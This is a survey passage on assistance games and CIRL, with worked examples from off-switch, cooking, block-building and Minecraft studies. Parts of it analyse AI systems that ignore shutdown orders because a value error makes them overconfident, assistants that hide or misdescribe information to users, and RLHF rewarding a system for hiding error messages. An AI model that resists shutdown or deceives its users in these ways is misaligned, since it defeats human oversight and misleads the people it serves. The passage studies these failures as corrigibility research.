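CIRL also takes place over many steps. Harsanyi's theory covers such games because his strategies are complete plans, but it reduces each player's part to a single choice of plan. CIRL keeps the steps separate because the assistant learns between them. Each time the human acts, the assistant multiplies its probability for each θ by the chance that a human with that θ would have acted this way, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Her actions therefore both earn reward and give the assistant information about θ. She may give up some reward now so that the assistant serves her better later, without anyone having to write teaching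 or learning into the players' objectives.

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, a machine infers a reward function by passively watching a person who acts as if she were alone.

### Where the model came from

The match with Harsanyi is close, but the founding texts do not cite him, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked at his university. They present CIRL as a Markov game, which moves from state to state as the players act. Their main theorem comes from decentralised control, the study of several controllers who share an objective but not their information. They discuss the economics of principals and agents, such as an employer designing incentives for an employee, mainly for contrast. An employee has desires of his own, whereas in their view an artificial agent is misaligned only because nobody has managed to write down the right reward function for it.

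*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) does not cite Harsanyi either. In its "hidden-goal" problems, chance draws a goal from a distribution, a person pursues it, and an assistant that cannot see the goal watches and helps. In Harsanyi's terms, the goal is the person's type and the distribution is the prior. But the person follows a fixed policy, which need not be a good one, so only the assistant makes choices and there is no game. CIRL made the person a second player. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which describes an assistant trained for a building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, cites the 2014 paper and CIRL as the origin of assistance games.

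In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Hadfield-Menell even calls θ the human's "type", but the bibliography has no entry for Harsanyi. So the link is structural, and the assistance game was derived from Markov games and decentralised control. Later writers make the connection more explicit. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) recasts the assistance game as a signalling game, a standard kind of Bayesian game in which an informed player moves first. In this version, the human's type includes both her tastes and the random errors in her choices. Garrido-Merchán treats Harsanyi's opening lottery and the addition of a hidden parameter to a decision problem as the same construction.

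### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate CIRL with a two-move game. A human wants office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Since the payoffs are linear in θ, the assistant needs to know only the average θ given what it has seen. It does best to make 90 staples if that average is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if it is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between.

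Suppose she first acts as she would alone. She makes two of whichever item she prefers, and one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2. If she makes two staples, the assistant infers that θ is below 1/2, with an average of 1/4, and makes 90 more staples. If she makes two paperclips, it makes 90 more paperclips, and if she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each. The average total value is 69.

She can do better against this assistant. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00. But two staples lead the assistant to make 90 staples, worth 45.9, while one of each leads it to make 50 of each, worth 50. By giving up 0.02 she gains 4.1. For any θ, her choice is between these totals:

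| She makes | The assistant makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

One of each is best for her when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). The assistant's replies are still best against this new plan, so the two policies form an equilibrium, the best one. Its average value is 69.27, compared with 69.28 if the assistant could see θ directly, so the assistant learns nearly everything it can use from her one action.

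Teaching adds little here because acting naturally already conveys so much. It mattered far more in a simulation in which a human steered a robot around a grid for half the game. The robot then started from a random square and chose its own moves. An expert acting alone heads for the most rewarding spot and stays there, which teaches the robot little about the rest of the map, while a teacher visits each rewarding area. Hadfield-Menell reports the robot's regret, which is the reward it lost by not knowing θ, over 500 random reward functions. With three features in the reward function, regret was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after teaching. With ten features, it was 16.1 and 4.3. The human in these tests was an algorithm, so the results don't show whether people teach this way.

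### Agreeing on a code

The office-supplies game has other equilibria. Suppose the human makes two paperclips to ask for staples, and two staples to ask for paperclips. Asking for staples then gives a total of 2θ + 90(1 − θ), or 90 − 88θ. She makes one of each when θ is between 39/88 and 49/88. An assistant that expects this code and sees two paperclips infers that θ is low, so it makes 90 staples. She can't gain by switching to the natural code if the assistant doesn't switch too, because she would get 90 of the wrong item. The average total in this equilibrium is 68.28, about 1 less than in the best one. All six ways of pairing her three actions with the assistant's three are equilibria.

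A mismatch lowers the average much more than a poor code does. If she uses the natural code and the assistant reads it in reverse, the average falls to 24.80. An assistant that ignored her and always made 50 of each would average 51.50, even if she just made what she liked best.

The natural code has a small advantage in this game because the items she makes as signals are also useful. When signals have no value of their own, the players have no reason to prefer one code to another, and Garrido-Merchán notes that two separate training runs will then generally produce incompatible languages. Hadfield-Menell constructs a case in which a human demonstrates a route in a place where lava makes no difference, and the robot must later choose between an area with lava and one without. Some humans like lava and others dislike it just as strongly. Several routes are equally good for her. If she picks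 one at random, the robot learns nothing about lava, and this is an equilibrium. In a better equilibrium, one route means "lava is good" and another means "lava is bad". Swapping the two meanings works just as well, so two optimal robots could draw opposite conclusions from the same demonstration.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that finding an optimal pair of policies does not solve the game. Such a pair is the best the human and the assistant could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. Harsanyi warned that in bargaining, players who already know their types may reject a plan made before they learned them. In an assistance game the two players have identical payoffs, so no type of human gains by abandoning her part of an optimal pair alone. The difficulty is that a real person and a real assistant have not coordinated before the person learns θ.

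### One planner in place of two

Even without that difficulty, the optimal pair still has to be computed. Planning for several agents with a shared reward and separate observations is extremely hard in general, because each agent may have to track what the others have seen and believe. In CIRL only θ is private, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a POMDP, a problem in which one agent acts step by step in a world whose state it cannot fully see.

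The single agent is an imagined coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step, it chooses an action for the assistant and a rule for the human. The rule, a one-step type-contingent strategy, assigns an action to every possible θ. The human takes the action assigned to her own θ. The coordinator sees her action, eliminates every θ to which the rule assigned a different action, and chooses again.

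The hidden state consists of the world state and θ, so there are |X| · |Θ| hidden states, where |X| is the number of world states and |Θ| is the number of possible values of θ. Every pair of policies in the game corresponds to a coordinator policy with the same value. A standard result about POMDPs then implies that some optimal pair depends only on the current state, the assistant's belief and, for the human, θ.

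The price is the number of rules. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a cooking game to show the problem. The human wants either a sandwich, made from two units of bread and one of meat, or a soup, made from one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At each step each player prepares one unit of an ingredient or does nothing, which gives each of them four actions. A rule for the human picks one of four actions for each recipe, so there are 4² = 16 rules, and with the assistant's four actions the coordinator has 64 options at every step. With ten recipes there would be 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 rules and more than four million options. In general the number of options is

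|Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ|,

which grows exponentially with the number of things the human might want.

Malik and colleagues remove the exponential factor by working out the human's best action for each θ separately. Their method plans backwards from the last step. It considers a plan σ for the assistant, consisting of an action aᴿ now and a follow-up plan σ(aᴴ) for each action the human might take. Given σ, a human who knows θ and the state can work out what each of her actions would lead to. The value of σ in state x for a human with parameter θ is therefore

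V(σ, x, θ) = r(x; θ) + γ · max ∑ T(x′ | x, aᴴ, aᴿ) · V(σ(aᴴ), x′, θ),

where the maximum is over her actions aᴴ and the sum is over next states x′. With ten recipes, this means comparing four actions for each recipe, or 40 values per state for each plan, in place of more than a million rules. The coordinator now has to choose only the assistant's action.

The shortcut loses nothing because the rule that is best on average is also best for each type, which is also why Harsanyi's two definitions of equilibrium agree. It works because the human knows the state. If she were also missing information, she would have to average over what she did not know, and the planner would have to track her beliefs as well.

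The change made exact solvers several orders of magnitude faster. The remaining problem can still be hard, since even the hidden-goal problems of Fern and colleagues, which have a fixed human policy and deterministic dynamics, are as hard as general POMDPs in the worst case.

In solutions to the cooking game, a human who wants soup starts with the tomatoes. An assistant that sees her start with bread can infer that she wants a sandwich, although both recipes need bread. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would not yield this inference, because a person cooking alone might start either recipe with bread.

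Malik and colleagues also extend the method to people who make mistakes. They replace the maximum with an average over the human's actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one given its value to her. The assistant's plan is then optimal for a fallible human if the model of her mistakes is right.

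## Assistance games when their assumptions fail

A pair of policies that is optimal in the model is optimal in practice only if the model is right. The assistant's prior has to include what the human really wants, and she has to act roughly as the assistant expects. Only she can have private information, and the two must share a payoff. Researchers have dropped these assumptions one at a time. In some cases the loss is small, but in others the assistant ignores an order to shut down.

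### The prior and the off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot with a plan that is worth U to a human. Only the human knows U, which is her type and is drawn at random from a prior. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

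Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 4. If the robot waits, a rational human stops it exactly when the plan is bad, so waiting is worth 8. In general, waiting beats the robot's next best option by

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)}.

Her decision gives the robot free information about U, so Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

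Human error weakens this incentive. If she decides wrongly one time in ten, waiting is still worth 6.8 in the example. But for a robot that is 99 per cent sure of its plan, acting has an expected value of 9.7 and waiting about 8.9, so it acts without asking. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car should not offer an off switch to a toddler travelling alone. Designers can't simply make the robot as unsure as possible, because in simulations it was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice.

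The assistant's uncertainty helps only if its prior includes the human's true θ. In the office-supplies game, suppose the prior rules out any θ above 0.5. The assistant's average θ then stays below 5/9, the point above which it would make only paperclips. A human with θ = 0.9 gets at most 50 from it, instead of the 81 that 90 paperclips would be worth to her. More evidence does not help, because under Bayes' rule a value with zero prior probability stays at zero. Harsanyi's consistency conditions do not rule out this error.

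Similarly, Hadfield-Menell shows in his thesis that if a robot's model omits something the person cares about, the robot may keep making mistakes indefinitely, however many orders she gives it.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that such errors can also defeat the off switch. In his example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error and the system calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty system prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so nothing the human can tell it about θ changes its choice. In 5 per cent of games the system is faulty and θ is 1. The loss of 50 in those games lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5. The other games are worth at most 2 each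 and can add no more than 1.9, so her average is negative.

Adding a shutdown command changes nothing, because the faulty system also calculates that carrying on is better than stopping. Carey then considers some repairs:

- **Hard-wiring the command:** The human orders the safe action and shuts the system down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. This fails if the system can avoid the states in which the command works.
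- **Paying the system to shut down:** With a large enough reward, a system without the error shuts down too, and does no useful work.
- **Paying it exactly what it would otherwise have expected to earn:** This works if avoiding the button has a small cost, and fails if avoiding it has a small benefit.

The off-switch theorem is still true, since it assumes that the robot has the right beliefs about θ. But Carey argues that people need an off switch most when something like that assumption has failed. He prefers a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, along with a system that has no incentive to remove it.

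*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether it is a feature or a bug that an assistant may ignore a shutdown order from a human who is likely to be wrong. It is a feature if the assistant's confidence is justified. But an assistant with a sign error is just as confident, and it cannot tell from its own reasoning whether its confidence is justified.

### When the human does not play her part

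The assistant interprets the human's actions by assuming that she follows a certain strategy, but she may follow a different one. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) compare a literal robot, which assumes that the human acts as if she were alone, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes that she is trying to teach a literal robot.

Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that walking on the grass is allowed or forbidden, and sees a person take the pavement. If grass is forbidden, she always takes the pavement. If it is allowed, she takes either route with equal probability when acting as if alone, but always takes the grass when teaching the robot. A literal robot, which assumes she is acting as if alone, therefore raises its probability that grass is forbidden to 2/3. A pedagogic robot, which assumes she is teaching, becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is a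 mistake if she wasn't teaching and just happened to take the pavement.

Milli and Dragan prove that this kind of mistake is the worse one in any game with a shared payoff. Let H₀ be the policy of a human who acts as if alone, and R₀ the robot's best reply to it. Let H₁ be a teaching policy that does at least as well as H₀ against R₀, and R₁ the best reply to H₁. If U is the shared payoff, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

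The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best reply to its own human, and the middle step holds by the definition of H₁. So a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a human who isn't teaching.

Milli and Dragan also tested the robots on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved around a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the player points, which gives eight possible reward functions. In half of the experiment, participants were paid only for their own points. In the other half, they also earned whatever a learner scored after watching them. The pedagogic robot did best with simulated teachers, but with real people who were trying to teach, the literal robot guessed the reward function at least as accurately. One reason is that people vary, and the teaching model was a better fit than the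 literal model for only 70 per cent of those trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent and the literal robot's hardly changed. This variation explains only part of the gap, and giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people better did not improve its guesses.

A literal robot has a different weakness, which Lazarski and Fisac's *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* illustrates with toy blocks. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, the person first. She wants either shape A, which needs both new blocks at the side, or shape B, which needs one at the side and one on top. If she wants B and acts as if alone, she is equally likely to start at the side or on top. A literal robot that gives A a prior probability *b* therefore raises it to 2*b*/(1 + *b*) when it sees a side block.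 If *b* is below 1/3, this probability is still below 1/2, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If she starts on top, the robot adds a side block and again completes B, so with *b* below 1/3 a person who wants A cannot get it.

A pedagogic robot reasons that somebody who wanted B would have started on top, which is the clearer signal, so a side block must mean A. If *b* is 0.2, the chances of building the right shape are:

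| | She acts as if alone | She teaches |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal robot** | 80% | 80% |
| **Pedagogic robot** | 60% | 100% |

These figures fit Milli and Dragan's ranking, since the pedagogic robot does worst with a person who isn't teaching. But a person who knows how the robot interprets her can get either shape, whatever the robot's prior. Lazarski and Fisac think this control matters even if the robot's model of her is inaccurate. Their argument is good for a robot whose users will learn how it interprets them, but weaker for one that strangers use once.

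They prove that the human's first action reveals the goal to the robot whenever two conditions hold. Each goal must have best signalling actions that no other goal shares, and the reward lost by signalling must be negligible compared with what the pair could get if the robot knew the goal. The human and robot then reach an optimal equilibrium after one round of reasoning about each other, and an algorithm can find it in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player. The office-supplies game does not meet these conditions, because three actions cannot distinguish infinitely many values of θ.

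The theorem also holds only in the limit of perfect rationality. In the block game with a low *b*, a literal robot would almost always build B whichever block came first, so a person who wants B has only a tiny incentive to start on top. That incentive shrinks exponentially as the imagined literal robot becomes more reliable, and ordinary people may not act on it.

### When the assistant has private information

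CIRL assumes that both players see the state of the world. In practice an assistant often knows things that the human doesn't, and then both players have more than one type. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) find three reasons why an assistant that shares the human's payoff might still interfere with what she sees.

One reason for an assistant to hide information from a user is to tell her something. Suppose she asks her computer for a list of the available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, so that she can install one. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but it can only remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions. Each removal by itself deprives her of information, but if she knows the policy, she learns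 more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies never interferes with her information, when interference is judged by what she can learn if she takes the assistant's whole policy into account. If the assistant can send her messages freely, it doesn't need to hide anything, although they note that in practice messages take time and people may misunderstand them.

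An assistant may also interfere to learn what a person wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers that differ only in a detail she hardly cares about. The assistant can misdescribe one of them so that her choice reveals a preference that will matter later. She could reveal that preference without being misled, but only if she and the assistant had agreed on a code that overrides her immediate preference. Free communication in both directions also removes this reason to interfere.

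The remaining reason is human error. Suppose one setting is worth nothing and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual tells her which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary tells her only which is better. In the standard model of noisy choice, people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With the manual, she often errs when the better setting is worth only 1, and she gets 3.86 on average. With the summary, she always chooses between expected values of 4 and 0, and she gets 3.93 on average. An assistant that hides information from people because they might misuse it is troubling, and here that behavior follows from a shared payoff and one particular model of human error.

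Differences in information matter for the off switch too. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL assistant shuts down when it should if several conditions hold, including that it knows everything the human has observed. Otherwise it may not be able to tell what her order means.

### When payoffs differ

With several humans, the players no longer share one payoff, even if the assistant tries to serve everyone. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study an assistant that watches what each person does and then combines their payoffs, for example by adding them up.

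In the office-supplies game, a person who shares an assistant with someone else can gain by misreporting her preferences. Suppose two people have θ = 0.6 and θ = 0.4, and the assistant maximizes the sum of their payoffs based on the θ each reports. If both are honest, it makes 50 of each item, worth 50 to each person. If the first person claims that her θ is 0.9, the average reported θ rises to 0.65 and the assistant makes 90 paperclips, worth 54 to her and 36 to the second person. He can protect himself by claiming a θ of 0.1.

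Choosing a better rule does not remove the problem in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem about voting that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973. When people care little about the demonstrations themselves, a deterministic rule can always give each person a strategy that is best whatever the others do only if it lets one person decide or allows only two outcomes. In their computer experiment with a standard inverse reinforcement learning method, when two simulated people want very different things, one of them does better by not demonstrating what he really likes.

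People have less reason to exaggerate their preferences when they demonstrate them through choices they have to live with, because exaggerating then means giving up something they value. Fickinger and colleagues show that this reduces the number of situations in which people benefit from lying, and use it to design a nearly efficient system in which the robot decides whose turn it is to choose.

When the players' interests are completely opposed, the informed player wants to hide its type. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model a hacker who knows what he is after and a defender who doesn't. The hacker's gain is the defender's loss, and both know the prior over his aims. As in CIRL, the players avoid the endless regress of beliefs. But no single coordinator can plan for two opponents, so the game can't be reduced to a POMDP as CIRL can.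 The defender also can't update its beliefs in the usual way, because that would require knowing the hacker's strategy. Zhang and colleagues instead compute the defender's strategy from an auxiliary game. In simulated attacks, this strategy outperformed those from existing multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning.

### Solving larger games

Even when every assumption holds, researchers still have to compute the solution to an assistance game. Earlier assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in Minecraft with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Both players earn a point for each correct block that either one places or removes, and both lose a point for each incorrect one.

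They do not look for an equilibrium. They fix a model of the human and train the assistant to be the best reply, which leaves a POMDP. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly at this. Early in training most of the assistant's guesses are wrong and lose points, so it learns to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. A neural network predicts the plan and the person's next moves, and a search procedure uses those predictions to choose actions during training. On houses that were not in the training data, with a simulated human, the results were:

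| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Basic PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The model of the human also mattered. After ten minutes, real people building alone had finished 80 per cent of a house. Models that assumed near-optimal play had finished at least 99 per cent, and the best pure imitation model had finished 41 per cent. A model that combined imitation with planning had finished 75 per cent, and Laidlaw and colleagues used it for their final assistant.

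They then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert helper, much as developers fine-tune language models on examples of good answers. Real participants rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and a human expert's at 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When somebody broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

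AssistanceZero is not guaranteed to be optimal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* provides guarantees for a simpler game that the two players repeat many times. In each round, the human learns her current preference and acts, the assistant responds, and both see the reward. Even this game is hard to optimize because the number of pairs of policies grows exponentially with the number of possible preferences, as in the cooking game.

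The paper gives the human and the assistant separate learning algorithms that run in polynomial time. Over T rounds, together they earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the players share a codebook from the start, the total shortfall grows only as about √T. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

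This partly answers the question of how two players could settle on a code, since they can learn one by playing. The human's algorithm plans for both players but rarely changes its plan, so the assistant has time to adapt. The guarantee applies only if the human follows that algorithm and earlier rounds do not influence her preferences. It is also weak in some games. In the office-supplies game, the guaranteed 63 per cent of the best average is about 44, while an assistant that ignores the human gets 51.50. The algorithms may do much better than the guarantee.

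### Assistance games and current AI training

No developer seems to have said publicly that it trains a deployed assistant by solving an assistance game, though companies don't publish all their methods. The usual approach includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. *Coopshift* (2026) lists the training stages for one openly documented model from the chip company NVIDIA. After RLHF, the model goes through rounds of training that reward following explicit instructions, solving mathematical problems, writing code that passes tests and repairing software.

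Emmons and colleagues point out that RLHF can be modelled as an assistance game in which the human sees pairs of the assistant's attempts and her only action is to pick one. But in an assistance game the assistant maximizes the human's true payoff, while in RLHF it maximizes an estimate based on what evaluators approved of, and they may have missed something. Earlier researchers had shown that RLHF can therefore reward a system for hiding error messages.

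An optimal assistant may do the opposite. Suppose it installs software on a machine whose error log is off, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without the log, she would lose 0.5 on average by running the experiment, so she doesn't run it. With the log, she runs it only when the installation worked, and gains 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore turns the log on, although half the time this reveals a failure.

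Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how to train a language model this way. The chat messages would be the players' actions, and a written description of a task would be θ. One language model would play the human, and another, which can see the description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. Some recent experiments come close to this setup. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes assistants that learn from conversations with simulated users, where a judge knows the user's goal but the assistant does not. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports similar training for a small assistant with 1.5 billion parameters, and in one version the simulated user supplies the reward.

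These experiments depend on how well the simulated users match real ones. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) finds that language models trained as assistants simulate users poorly because they are too cooperative and too orderly. It instead trains a model specifically to write as users do, and this model behaves more like real users.
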